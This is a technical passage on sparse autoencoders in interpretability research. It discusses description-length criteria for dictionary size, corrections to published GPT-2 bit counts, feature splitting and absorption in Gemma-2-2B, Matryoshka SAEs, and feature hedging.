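If activations are sums of a definite number of features, minimizing the description length ought to recover that number. In the May 2023 issue of *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic went further and suggested defining features as "the simplest factorization of the activations". The factorization splits a table of activations into a sparse code and a dictionary. A larger dictionary takes more information to write down, but it may allow a sparser code that takes less information.

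Anthropic tested this on synthetic data. The team generated sparse vectors with a known number of entries, projected them at random into 32 dimensions, and tried to recover the original entries using dictionaries with different sizes and L1 coefficients. To measure information, they sorted the entries of both matrices into a histogram with 100 bins and added up how surprising each entry was, then plotted this total against the squared error. The solutions "bounced" at the true dictionary size, meaning that no other size gave a better combination of error and information. The dictionaries at the bounce also matched the true directions best.

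Anthropic wrote that a bounce in real data would be significant evidence that there are "real features" to find. The synthetic test shows only that the method works when its assumptions hold, since the data came from the kind of process that dictionary learning assumes. Anthropic also expected to change the formulation of the measure. The largest entry in any of the experiments set the range of the histogram, so a single extreme value could make the bins coarser for every run.

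Five months later, the same group reported on a language model. Bricken and colleagues chose a one-layer model partly because it would probably have few enough features for a small dictionary to cover, which should also have made the simplest factorization easier to find. As described earlier, however, total information did not generally track how interpretable or sparse the latents were. The group instead judged its SAEs by reading the latents, counting how many ever fired and how often, checking the reconstruction error, and testing the method on toy models.

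The failure may have occurred because real activations contain a lot of detail with no sparse structure, while the synthetic data contained only sparse structure. If the measure counts every bit of that detail, an SAE with hundreds of active latents can remove more bits from the error than it adds to the code. The failure would then be a problem with the tolerance and would not show that the model has no definite set of features.

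### MDL-SAEs

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, make the tolerance explicit. In their setup, a sender transmits an SAE's decoder once and a code for each activation, so that a receiver can reconstruct the activations to within a tolerance ε. The best SAE is the one that meets this tolerance with the fewest total bits.

Minimizing description length alone would be a poor guide to interpretability, because the best compressor might be a complicated nonlinear decoder that nobody could understand. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore require *independent additivity*, which means that the explanation of several active latents together is approximately the sum of their separate explanations. Without this property, understanding a dictionary of 25,000 latents could mean understanding over 300 million pairs, as well as larger combinations. An ordinary SAE's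 reconstructions have this property because its decoder adds up one direction per active latent. Some decoders that arrange latents in trees have it too.

They also take independent additivity to mean that the description length is the sum of the latents' individual entropies. If latents tend to fire together, a code that exploits the pattern would be shorter than this sum, but the receiver could no longer decode each latent separately. The requirement therefore helps determine which code to use, for the sake of human readers rather than compression.

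Their selection procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a tolerance, either for squared error or for the damage to the language model's predictions when it runs on the reconstructions.
2. Train SAEs with different dictionary sizes and L0 values that all meet the tolerance.
3. Round the latents' values as coarsely as the tolerance allows.
4. Compute the entropy of each latent's rounded values and add up the results.
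5. Choose the SAE with the smallest total.

There is no rule for the first step. The second takes a lot of compute because choosing one SAE requires training a whole set, and Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest that future work could put the entropy directly into the training loss.

They tried the procedure on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. All the SAEs had a squared error of about 0.0150 on held-out images, and rounding each active value to about 5 bits raised that by only 0.0001. Narrow dictionaries with a high L0 needed many bits for the values, and their latents looked like dots and small fragments. Wide dictionaries with a low L0 needed many bits to specify which latents were active, and their latents looked like whole digits from the dataset. The shortest description lay in between, where the latents were strokes that several digits could share.

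This result is attractive because people would also describe a digit in strokes, and strokes were not built into the procedure. Ayonrinde and colleagues call the minimum a "similar bounce" to Anthropic's, and it appears in data that was not synthetic. However, the data consists of images rather than network activations, and they report the minimum at only one tolerance.

Fel and colleagues found minima in description length for the vision model DINOv3 as they varied how many directions each unit of the dictionary has. They call these minima shallow and the grid coarse, and they trust only the direction of the effect. Bereska and colleagues found that a count of effective features plateaued as their dictionaries grew, in a small network trained on a parity task. These are the closest results on real activations, but neither shows a bounce at a particular dictionary size in a language model.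 The attempt by Bricken and colleagues remains the most direct test of that idea.

### The GPT-2 figures

Ayonrinde and colleagues also estimate description lengths for a language model, using a simple upper bound. If an SAE has *D* latents and sends each active value with *B* bits, then

$$\text{description length} \;\lesssim\; L_0\,(B + \log_2 D).$$

They use minimum description length to argue that SAEs should be sparse, but not too sparse. Their example is an SAE for GPT-2 small with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per value. They compare it with two extremes. One sends the 768 numbers of the activation directly, and the other gives a separate latent to every possible text of 128 tokens, so only one latent is active at a time. The last of their figures contains a mistake.

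| Code | Bits per activation, as published | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with 65 of 25,000 latents active | 1,405 | about 1,100 |
| The 768 numbers themselves | 5,376 | 5,376 |
| One latent for every possible text | 13,993 | about 2,006 |

GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257¹²⁸ possible 128-token texts, and it takes 128 × log₂ 50,257 ≈ 1,999 bits to pick one. The bound adds 7 bits for the value, which gives 2,006. The published figure comes from multiplying by 7 instead of adding it. The first row changes because the bound includes bits for the order of the active latents, which the receiver doesn't need. Identifying an unordered set of 65 latents takes about 647 bits, and their values take another 455.

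The SAE still has the shortest code, but its advantage over the sparsest extreme falls from a factor of ten to less than two. The other two codes swap order, and the direct code is now the longest. It should be slightly longer still, at 6,144 bits, because activations can be negative and 7 bits leave no room for a sign. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because the SAE explains only 93% of the variance while they count the other codes as lossless.

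The larger problem is that the figures leave out the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues reason that the decoder has a fixed size while the number of activations grows, so the decoder's contribution to the description length per activation becomes negligible. In a forum version of *Interpretability as Compression*, they explicitly state this as an assumption about dataset size. The assumption is reasonable for an ordinary SAE but fails for the extreme case they want to exclude.

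A real dataset contains only a tiny fraction of the possible texts. Suppose it has a billion activations and the dictionary has one latent for each. Picking one of a billion latents takes only 30 bits, far fewer than the SAE's 1,100, so this dictionary would give a much shorter description if we ignored the bits needed to send the dictionary itself. But the sender has to transmit a billion directions of 768 numbers each, and each direction is used only once. Even at 7 bits per number, that adds 5,376 bits per activation, exactly as many as sending the activations directly. More data doesn't reduce this number, because the dictionary grows as fast as the dataset. The bound omits these bits, and counting them rules out a dictionary that memorizes the dataset.

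### Ties that L0 cannot break

Description length may also help after training, when the dictionary is fixed and someone wants to explain a particular activation. In the earlier example, the first, second and fourth of the five directions were (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). The activation (3, 8, 0) is 3 times the first direction plus 8 times the second, but it is also 4 times the second plus 5 times the fourth. Both codes are exact and have two active latents, so neither the error nor L0 favours one of them. Yet if people have labelled the latents, the two codes explain the activation differently.

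In practice, researchers use whichever code the encoder produces. But the encoder is only a convenient way of finding codes, and a second encoder trained for the same dictionary could produce the other code. An L1 penalty would favour the second code, whose values add up to 9 instead of 11, but the goals of accuracy and sparsity don't justify using L1 as the tiebreaker.

Replacing L0 with description length gives a reason to prefer one explanation over another. Suppose the first latent is active on one activation in a thousand and the fourth on one in ten. A code that accounts for these frequencies needs about 7 fewer bits to report that the fourth is on and the first is off than to report the reverse. If the latents' values are about equally common, the explanation that uses the fourth latent is shorter and is preferred. If the value 5 were very unusual for the fourth latent, the preference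 could reverse.

This repair works only if the code uses the latents' actual frequencies. Under the simple bound, both codes take 2(*B* + log₂ 5) bits, so the tie remains. The repair is also somewhat circular, because the frequencies come from codes that an encoder has already chosen. The more often the encoder uses the fourth latent, the fewer bits it takes to specify that latent. Description length gives a consistent way to choose between explanations, but it doesn't establish that the network represents the fourth direction rather than the first.

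### The full code and what it leaves open

Fel and colleagues' fuller code, mentioned earlier, has four parts. For an ordinary SAE with *M* latents, of which *k* are active, and activations of *d* numbers, it is

$$L_\delta = \underbrace{\log_2\binom{M}{k}}_{\text{active set}} + \underbrace{\sum_i p_i\,\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{s_i^2}{\delta}}_{\text{values}} + \underbrace{\sum_j \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{r_j}{\delta}}_{\text{error}} + \underbrace{\frac{M(d-1)}{2N}\log_2 N}_{\text{dictionary}}.$$

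Here $p_i$ is how often latent *i* is active, and $s_i^2$ is the variance of its values when active. $r_j$ is the variance of the error along its *j*th principal direction, δ is the tolerance, and *N* is the number of activations that share the dictionary. Negative logarithms are set to zero, so the sender uses no bits to encode variation smaller than the tolerance.

Counting the bits needed to correct the error has a practical advantage over the MDL-SAE procedure. SAEs with different errors can be compared, because each one's description length includes the bits needed to bring its error down to the same level. Given a tolerance, a code and a dataset, the formula also ranks every combination of L0 and dictionary size, but the ranking depends on all three inputs.

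The tolerance δ has the largest effect. Suppose activations have 768 dimensions with equal variance in every direction, and an SAE leaves 20% of the variance unexplained in each. If δ is also 20% of the variance, the error adds no bits to the code. If δ is 1%, the error adds 768 × ½ log₂ 20 ≈ 1,660 bits. Identifying 64 active latents out of 32,768 takes only 664 bits, so at the stricter tolerance, using more latents can shorten the code by reducing the error. Fel and colleagues calculated the code length at tolerances of 1, 5, 10 and 20% and based their main results on 20%, the level that image classification could withstand but depth estimation could not.

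Even with the tolerance fixed, other choices in how description length is counted can reverse a comparison. Suppose two SAEs for activations of 768 numbers both meet the tolerance, so error adds nothing to either description length. One uses 100 of 16,384 latents at a time, and the other uses 75 of 1,048,576.

| What the code counts | 100 of 16,384 | 75 of 1,048,576 | Shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple bound, 7 bits per value | 2,100 | 2,025 | Larger dictionary |
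| Exact cost of the active set, 7 bits per value | 1,575 | 1,662 | Smaller dictionary |
| Exact cost of the active set, 11 bits per value | 1,975 | 1,962 | Larger dictionary |
| The same, plus the dictionary shared by 100 million activations | 1,976 | 2,068 | Smaller dictionary |

The first two rows differ only in their coding scheme. We have at least one reason to prefer the second, since it drops information the receiver doesn't need. But a code that used the latents' frequencies and their tendency to fire together could be shorter still. MDL alone would always favour the shorter code, so we need a separate argument, such as independent additivity, to stop at one that people can read latent by latent. Ayonrinde and colleagues also use such a code to argue that description length can discourage wasteful feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace one.

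In the third row the values need more precision, which counts against the SAE with more active latents. The MDL-SAE procedure rounds values as coarsely as the tolerance allows, but this does not determine how much of the permitted error should come from rounding and how much from the SAE. On MNIST, rounding accounted for less than 1% of the permitted error.

The last row adds the dictionary, whose description length is divided among the activations. With 100 million activations, the larger dictionary adds 107 bits per activation. With a billion, it adds only 12, and the larger dictionary again gives the shorter total description, by about one bit per activation. The network doesn't determine *N*, the number of activations, and researchers can generate as many as they have text and computing time for.

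The structure of the activations determines whether the dictionary size that MDL selects can keep growing with the amount of data collected. If the activations are sums of a finite number of features plus noise, extra latents eventually stop reducing the total description length, and with enough data the best dictionary size should settle near the true number of features, as it did in Anthropic's synthetic test. If there is always finer structure to describe, more data can always justify a larger dictionary.

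## Feature splitting and absorption as savings in code

As an SAE's dictionary grows, its latents usually become more specific. This added specificity may reveal a distinction that the network makes, or it may only lower the training loss. In feature splitting, several narrower latents replace one latent from the smaller dictionary. In absorption, a general latent remains but stops firing on cases that a more specific latent now covers.

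Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, give examples of splitting and absorption from SAEs for Google's language model Gemma-2-2B. In the splitting example, "starts with L" had split into a latent for uppercase L and a latent for lowercase l. Both are easy to describe, and anyone who wants to detect every initial L can combine them. In the absorption example, from another SAE, a latent fired on tokens that start with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word fired instead. Someone who had looked only at the S latent's typical examples would not guess that it had this exception.

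### From one base64 latent to many

Bricken and colleagues described splitting in 2023, when they compared dictionaries of increasing size, all trained on the same layer with the same L1 coefficient. In the dictionary with 512 latents, one latent fired on base64, which encodes arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. With 4,096 latents, three did, and with 16,384, many more did.

Two of the three latents were easy to tell apart, since one fired mostly on letters and the other on digits. This distinction helps the model predict the next token because its tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so a token made of digits is never followed by another. The digit latent therefore gave much less support to digits as the next token. The third latent seemed to follow no rule until Bricken and colleagues noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six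 spaces. It fired on base64 strings that encode ordinary text.

Latents for common words split much further. In one of the larger dictionaries, over a hundred latents responded mainly to "the" in different contexts. The smallest dictionary had a latent for "the" in mathematical prose, which made words like "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next. The dictionary of 16,384 had a narrower latent for "the" in machine learning texts, which made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely. The latents did not form a neat tree, because they could both split and merge from one dictionary to the next. The largest dictionary, with 131,072 latents, recovered 94.5% of the layer's contribution to predicting text, compared with 79% for the dictionary of 4,096.

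Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an ideal set of "true features", many of them in tight clusters of similar directions. A smaller dictionary would represent the same features less specifically. If so, the exact dictionary size matters less than it seems, because a small dictionary is a fair summary of a large one.

The conjecture requires splitting to end somewhere, but the training loss doesn't guarantee that it ends at anything meaningful. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, analysed an idealized version with an L1 penalty and a perfect encoder, in which widening the dictionary keeps refining the latents until every distinct direction in the data has its own. Shi and colleagues describe an even simpler case, from Makelov and colleagues, in which the data come from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions,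 with no finer structure in either cloud. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents still had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two, for every penalty weight up to about 7.

### Absorption in the first-letter task

Bricken and colleagues had also seen something like absorption. Their main latent for Arabic script did not fire on five examples of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), and a different Arabic latent fired on exactly those five. Chanin and colleagues named the pattern and looked for it systematically.

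Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a word as their test concept because the right answer is known for every input. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts containing solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word. They then trained a linear classifier, or probe, for each letter on the activations at the new word. Each probe gave a direction for its concept, such as "starts with S", that did not depend on any SAE. They then looked for the matching latents in the published Gemma Scope SAEs, which have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each.

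No SAE's latents detected first letters as well as the probes did. In SAEs with a low L0, the letter latents were precise but missed many cases. With a high L0, they missed fewer cases but gave more false alarms. The best compromise was an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the network and 50–100 in the second, but Chanin and colleagues caution against calling either range optimal, because the results also varied by letter.

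The S latent, which missed "short", was otherwise a good detector, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81. The "short" latent pointed only slightly along the probe's direction for S, with a cosine similarity of 0.12, about a fifth of the S latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation. Turning it off reduced the model's preference for the correct letter by more than 6 logits (the model's raw scores for possible next tokens), according to Shi and colleagues, while no other latent changed it by as much as 0.5. After Chanin and colleagues removed the S direction from the "short" latent, turning that latent off no longer had a significant effect. The "short" latent was therefore carrying the model's information that the word starts with S, though its label wouldn't show this.

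To count such cases, Chanin and colleagues looked at words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the letter's main latents. They counted a word as absorbed if one latent affected the answer far more than any other and pointed at least slightly along the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the share of the probe's correctly classified words that were absorbed. Average rates reached about 0.35, rising with dictionary size and falling with L0. Absorption appeared in every SAE they tested, including SAEs with L1 penalties and TopK SAEs for two other language models.

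These rates are rough. Chanin and colleagues set the thresholds by inspecting examples, and they consider the rate an underestimate because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed information or the main latent fires weakly. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has estimated the rate of false positives. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, where the model has already moved the letter information to another token. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measures partial absorption as well, and applies the test to families of related concepts in addition to letters.

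### Why the loss favours absorption

Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with four perpendicular features and an SAE with four latents. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When a specific feature could fire only together with a general one, the general feature's latent stayed off whenever the specific feature's latent fired, and the specific latent's direction became the sum of both features. The other two features remained independent and were unaffected.

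A short calculation explains the result. Let $v_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $v_2$ the direction for "short", perpendicular and of length one. Every activation is 0, $v_1$ or $v_1 + v_2$, since "short" never occurs without its S. Now take a family of SAEs in which δ, between 0 and 1, sets the amount of absorption:

| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction | Value on "short" |
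|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with S | $v_1 - \delta v_2$ | $v_1$ | $1 - \delta$ |
| Short | $v_2$ | $v_2 + \delta v_1$ | 1 |

Absorption lowers the loss on "short" without making the reconstruction less accurate. The reconstruction is $(1-\delta)v_1 + v_2 + \delta v_1 = v_1 + v_2$, which is exact for every δ, while the L1 penalty is 2 − δ, which falls as absorption increases. L0 stays at two until δ reaches 1, when the S latent turns off and L0 drops to one.

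Shi and colleagues point out that the proof covers only this one family and lets the decoder directions grow longer. With Anthropic's correction for length, the penalty on "short" is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which still falls from 2 to about 1.41 as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1.

The limitation to one family is more serious, but Dorrell's analysis largely removes it. Dorrell assumes nothing about how the data arise and shows that, at an optimum, no latent fires only when another is active. A "short" latent that fires only alongside an S latent breaks this rule, so an optimal dictionary can't contain both. The absence of a hierarchy among an SAE's latents is therefore not evidence that the network lacks one.

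More data or better training would not remove feature splitting and absorption. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* finds that merging and splitting can lower the loss even with unlimited data, and that absorption can follow when the choice of earlier latents changes what is left for later ones to explain. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) links feature hierarchies to absorbing solutions where training can settle.

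Absorption can be partial because real features vary in strength, while a single latent for "short" fixes the ratio between the two features it combines. When Chanin and colleagues let the general feature's strength vary, the general latent fired weakly as a correction, at 0.22 instead of 1, and turned off completely when the feature was weaker than usual. Milder absorption also appeared when the specific feature accompanied the general one only 95% of the time. Checking only whether the general latent was on would miss both effects.

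The sparsity coefficient λ can also push in the opposite direction, toward the general latent. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider a family of concepts, such as fruits, of which *k* are active at once. Each shares a common direction and has a part of its own with size α. With a penalty of λ per active latent, separate latents for the *k* fruits cost λ*k*. One shared "fruit" latent costs λ but leaves an error of α² for each fruit. The shared latent is cheaper when

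$$\lambda > \alpha^2\,\frac{k}{k-1}.$$

In all 30 settings that Zhang and colleagues tried with synthetic data, the formula predicted the point of change to within 15%. They call the collapse into a shared direction "absorption", which is nearly the reverse of how Chanin and colleagues use the word. For two fruits with α = 1, the threshold is 2. Whether a dictionary contains "fruit" or "apple" and "pear" can therefore depend on the same exchange rate that rate-distortion theory does not determine.

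### Two concepts that often coincide

L0 only roughly approximates the number of bits in a code, so a better count of bits might remove these incentives. Ayonrinde and colleagues test the idea on two yes-or-no concepts, A and B. One dictionary has a latent for each concept, and both latents fire when A and B occur together. Another has three latents that never fire together, for "A only", "B only" and "both". The direction for "both" is the sum of the other two, so the two dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well.

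The three-latent dictionary always has the lower L0 if A and B ever coincide. With two latents, L0 is $p_A + p_B$, where each *p* is how often the concept occurs. With three, it is $p_A + p_B - p_{AB}$, because an input with both concepts needs one latent instead of two. (Other researchers call this particular kind of split composition, as when "red" and "triangle" become "red triangle".)

The number of bits can go either way. If a latent is on with probability *p*, an ideal code for whether it is on takes

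$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits on average. Suppose that A and B each occur on 10% of inputs. Two latents then take 2 × *H*(0.1) = 0.938 bits, however often they coincide. If A and B are independent, they occur together on 1% of inputs, and the three latents take 2 × *H*(0.09) + *H*(0.01) = 0.954 bits. If they occur together on 8%, the three latents take 2 × *H*(0.02) + *H*(0.08) = 0.685.

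| How often A and B coincide | Measure | A and B | A only, B only, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | L0 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| | Bits, each latent coded separately | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| | Bits, best joint code | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| 8% | L0 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| | Bits, each latent coded separately | 0.938 | 0.685 |
| | Bits, best joint code | 0.680 | 0.680 |

The extra latent therefore increases description length when the concepts are unrelated and reduces it when they are closely related. At these frequencies, it starts to reduce description length when A and B occur together on about 2.5% of inputs, a correlation of roughly 0.16. This makes description length a better criterion than L0, which the extra latent always reduces.

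But the difference arises only because each latent is coded separately. Both dictionaries distinguish the same four situations: neither concept, A alone, B alone, or both. A code that uses the latents' joint distribution can give each situation a codeword suited to its frequency, so the expected code length is the same whether "both" turns on two latents or one. The best joint code takes 0.938 bits for either dictionary when A and B are independent and 0.680 bits when they occur together on 8% of inputs.

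The more the latents depend on each other, the more extra bits it takes to code them separately rather than jointly. At 8%, this excess is 0.258 bits for the two-latent dictionary and 0.005 bits for the three-latent one. Since the joint code is equally long for both, choosing the shorter separate code means choosing the dictionary whose latents are closer to independent. Compression alone doesn't require independent latents, so the choice has to be justified by Ayonrinde and colleagues' requirement of independent additivity.

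With a joint code, two latents always give the shorter total, because the activations take the same number of bits either way and a third direction adds bits to the dictionary. Under the formula from the previous section, one more direction for activations of 768 numbers adds about 10,000 bits, or 0.0001 bits per activation if 100 million activations share it. With separate codes, the third latent saves 0.253 bits per activation at 8%, thousands of times as much. Counting the dictionary's bits therefore does almost nothing to prevent this kind of split unless the combination is extremely rare.

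### Animals and birds

Absorption concerns the case in which one concept implies the other. Every bird is an animal, so an absorbing SAE has a "bird" latent and a "generic animal" latent that is silent on birds. The two never fire together, and L0 is $p_A$, the frequency of animals. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare this with a hierarchical code. The sender first reports whether there is an animal and then, only if there is one, whether it is a bird. The "animal" latent now fires on birds too, so L0 rises to $p_A + p_B$. (Ayonrinde and colleagues print the conditional probability of a bird given an animal in place of $p_B$, but L0 depends on how often the bird latent fires over all inputs.)

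The hierarchical code is never longer than the code for exclusive latents. The reason is the chain rule for entropy, by which the bits needed to describe two things together equal the bits for one plus the bits for the other once the first is known:

$$H(A,B) = H(p_A) + p_A\,H\!\left(\frac{p_B}{p_A}\right) \;\le\; H(p_A - p_B) + H(p_B).$$

The left side is the length of the hierarchical code, which is also the shortest possible length for distinguishing no animal, a bird and any other animal. The right side is the total length when the exclusive latents are encoded separately. Separate codes are never shorter than the best joint code, and they match it only when the latents are independent. Latents that exclude each other aren't independent, so the hierarchical code is strictly shorter whenever both birds and other animals occur.

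The advantage is small for rare concepts, however. If animals appear on 10% of inputs and birds on 2%, the lengths are as follows.

| Latents | How they are coded | L0 | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal, bird | Separately | 0.12 | 0.610 |
| Generic animal, bird | Separately | 0.10 | 0.544 |
| Animal, bird | Bird sent only if there is an animal | 0.12 | 0.541 |

The hierarchical code is less than 0.5% shorter than the code for the absorbing latents. The top two rows differ much more, because absorption shortens the description by 11% if the sender must code each latent separately. Replacing L0 with description length therefore removes the incentive to absorb only if the code can use the hierarchy.

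Ayonrinde and colleagues allow this exception because a person can still understand a small tree of concepts as one unit. The exception is reasonable, but the result depends on how far it extends. In the Boolean example at 8%, a sender could report A and then use a code for B that depends on whether A is present. This takes 0.680 bits with two latents, slightly less than the 0.685 for three, so the conclusion about splitting would also reverse. The strict tree rule forbids this code because B sometimes occurs without A. Description length gives a definite answer only after someone decides which dependencies between latents a reader can be expected to know.

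### Matryoshka SAEs

The most influential remedy changes the training loss instead of the code. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put several dictionaries inside one another, like Russian dolls. In their main experiment, the SAE had 65,536 latents and had to reconstruct each activation five times, using only the first 2,048 latents, then the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720, and finally all of them. The loss is the sum of the five errors:

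$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \{2048,\,\dots,\,65536\}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents. (Training also uses a small auxiliary term.)

Suppose that the innermost dictionary has the "animal" latent and only the larger ones have "bird", with perpendicular directions of length one. On a bird, the innermost dictionary can't represent the bird direction, which leaves a squared error of 1. If the animal latent is also silent, the error rises to 2. Absorption still saves one active latent, but it now adds 1 to the total error, so with a penalty of λ per latent it pays only when λ is above 1. In an ordinary SAE, it pays for any positive λ. (The SAEs in the main experiment fix L0 instead of λ, but a latent saved on one input can reduce the error on another, so a similar trade-off applies.)

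Bussmann and colleagues first tested the Matryoshka SAE on a synthetic tree of 20 features. It recovered the tree almost perfectly, while an ordinary SAE absorbed the general features. The comparison may favor the Matryoshka SAE, because the training details list automatic adjustment toward the true L0 only for that method. In a small model trained on children's stories, a dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, including names. In an ordinary dictionary of 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a latent for "Lily", but its latent for female names still fired on that name.

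On Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 40, Bussmann and colleagues compared Matryoshka SAEs with ordinary BatchTopK SAEs.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer to train. Their slightly worse reconstruction is expected because absorption and splitting let an SAE reconstruct more with the same L0. At higher L0 values, the language model's predictions suffered about equally when it ran on reconstructions from either kind of SAE, so some of the lost variance may not affect those predictions. As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, most of the Matryoshka SAEs' quality scores held steady or improved, while those of other designs often fell.

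The reduction in absorption is large enough to be convincing, at least for first letters, but some of the other reported gains are less certain. Bussmann and colleagues found clear improvements on two benchmarks that test whether removing a few latents removes one concept and leaves others intact. Chanin (2026) audited both benchmarks in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and recommends against using either to evaluate SAEs. When the tests removed 500 latents, scores fell as training continued, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. The audit didn't cover the absorption measure, which is meant to diagnose one specific problem.

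Matryoshka SAEs also require choices that ordinary SAEs don't: the number of nested dictionaries and the size of each. The sizes determine which concepts count as general. Chanin trained Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in the number of levels, from one to four, using three random seeds for each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the versions, and four of those measured reconstruction, so current benchmarks can hardly settle how many levels are right. The small inner dictionaries may also be prone to hedging, in which a latent mixes in parts of features that have no latent of their own.

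Shi and colleagues' more basic objection is that nesting imposes a hierarchy in advance without showing that the network uses one. A Matryoshka SAE would arrange its latents from general to specific even if the network represented "Lily" and "female name" as unrelated. Chanin and colleagues suggest a way to look for hierarchies without imposing them. In an ordinary SAE, absorption gives the general latent's encoder direction a negative component of the specific feature that its decoder direction lacks. This mismatch might reveal which latents are related, although it could have other causes.

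Later methods handle hierarchy in different ways. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) builds it into the SAE's structure, which makes the relations between latents explicit and saves computation. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm that picks one latent at a time to explain what the previous ones left over. *Tree SAE* (2026) also learns a hierarchy, and its evaluation still relies on the first-letter task. *C²R* (2026) instead penalizes redundant firing patterns directly. It criticizes Matryoshka SAEs for losing accuracy and for lacking a clear theoretical explanation of why nesting should work.

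### Discoveries and waste

Whether a split is worth having depends partly on how it will be used. Chanin and colleagues see little harm in separate latents for uppercase and lowercase L, and for some purposes the pair is more useful than a single latent. They consider absorption much worse because it makes latents unreliable as detectors. A latent that seemed to track deceptive behaviour might fail to fire in some cases for no visible reason, and looking at the examples where it fires would not reveal those misses.

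For Ayonrinde and colleagues, a split is desirable if it introduces a new conceptual distinction and undesirable if it uses up latents without explaining more. As an example of waste, they cite the dozens of latents that Bricken and colleagues found for the token "P" at the start of words. Bricken and colleagues interpret the same latents in nearly the opposite way. They were puzzled when a small dictionary had only a single latent for "P", because the model has simpler ways to learn what usually follows one particular token and should not need this layer for it. They concluded that the small dictionary had merged many features, which share the label "P" but occur in different contexts and each have their own effect on the output.

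Description length includes the extra bits needed for such a split. Dividing one latent into *m* equally common ones leaves L0 unchanged, but the sender must specify which of the *m* is on. That takes about log₂ *m* more bits each time, or 1 bit for two kinds of L and 6.6 bits for a hundred kinds of "the". The split is worthwhile if it saves at least that many bits in describing the error. The SAE's loss leaves out these extra bits, which is one reason it can favour 1,000 latents for two clouds of points.

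The size of the saving depends on the tolerance. Suppose a single latent for L leaves an error with variance *s*² along the direction that separates uppercase from lowercase. With the Gaussian code from the previous section, correcting that error to within a tolerance δ takes ½ log₂(*s*²/δ) bits. Splitting the latent avoids this correction but adds 1 bit, so it shortens the total code only if *s*² is more than four times δ. Whether to split can therefore change with the tolerance even when the concepts stay the same. A code designed for just two cases would need only 1 bit to correct the error, which would leave the two options tied.

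The conflict with human judgment is sharper when concepts are correlated. One benchmark used by Bussmann and colleagues starts from data in which nurses are always female, and tests whether researchers can remove gender from a classifier without removing profession. This task requires separate latents for "nurse" and "female". But when two concepts coincide this often, both L0 and description length with separate codes favour latents that combine them. Any regularity in the data can be used to shorten the code, including one that a researcher may want to remove.

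Splitting a latent can also be a mistake. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a "punctuation marks" latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks. The model's behaviour may depend on the abstract category, which the split would remove from the dictionary. The code and the reconstruction error can't show whether it does, because they describe only the activations and not how later layers use them.

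A more direct test is to intervene on the narrower latents and compare their effects. The base64 latents do well on this comparison, since the latents for letters and digits support different predictions. The latents for "the" in different kinds of technical prose also support different predictions. Other splits look much worse. In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues found that information about which of two positions a name occupied was spread over at least ten latents, each active on a small set of prompts with no recognizable theme. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that those latents play separate roles in the model.

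## The claim that each model has one correct L0

Rate-distortion theory and description length can pick an L0 only if someone supplies a tolerance. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso avoid using one in *Sparse but Wrong* (August 2025; ICML 2026). They argue that L0 has a correct value, that SAEs trained at other values learn wrong directions, and that most SAEs in use have too low an L0. Their argument grew out of work on dictionaries that are too small.

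### Hedging in small dictionaries

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that when a dictionary has fewer latents than there are features, a latent that tracks one feature often mixes in others. They call this hedging. In one experiment, they trained an SAE with a single latent on activations made from two perpendicular features of size 1, which we can call "animal" and "bird". Animals occurred on 25% of inputs, and a fifth of those inputs also had a bird. The latent learned the animal direction with about a quarter as much of the bird direction mixed in.

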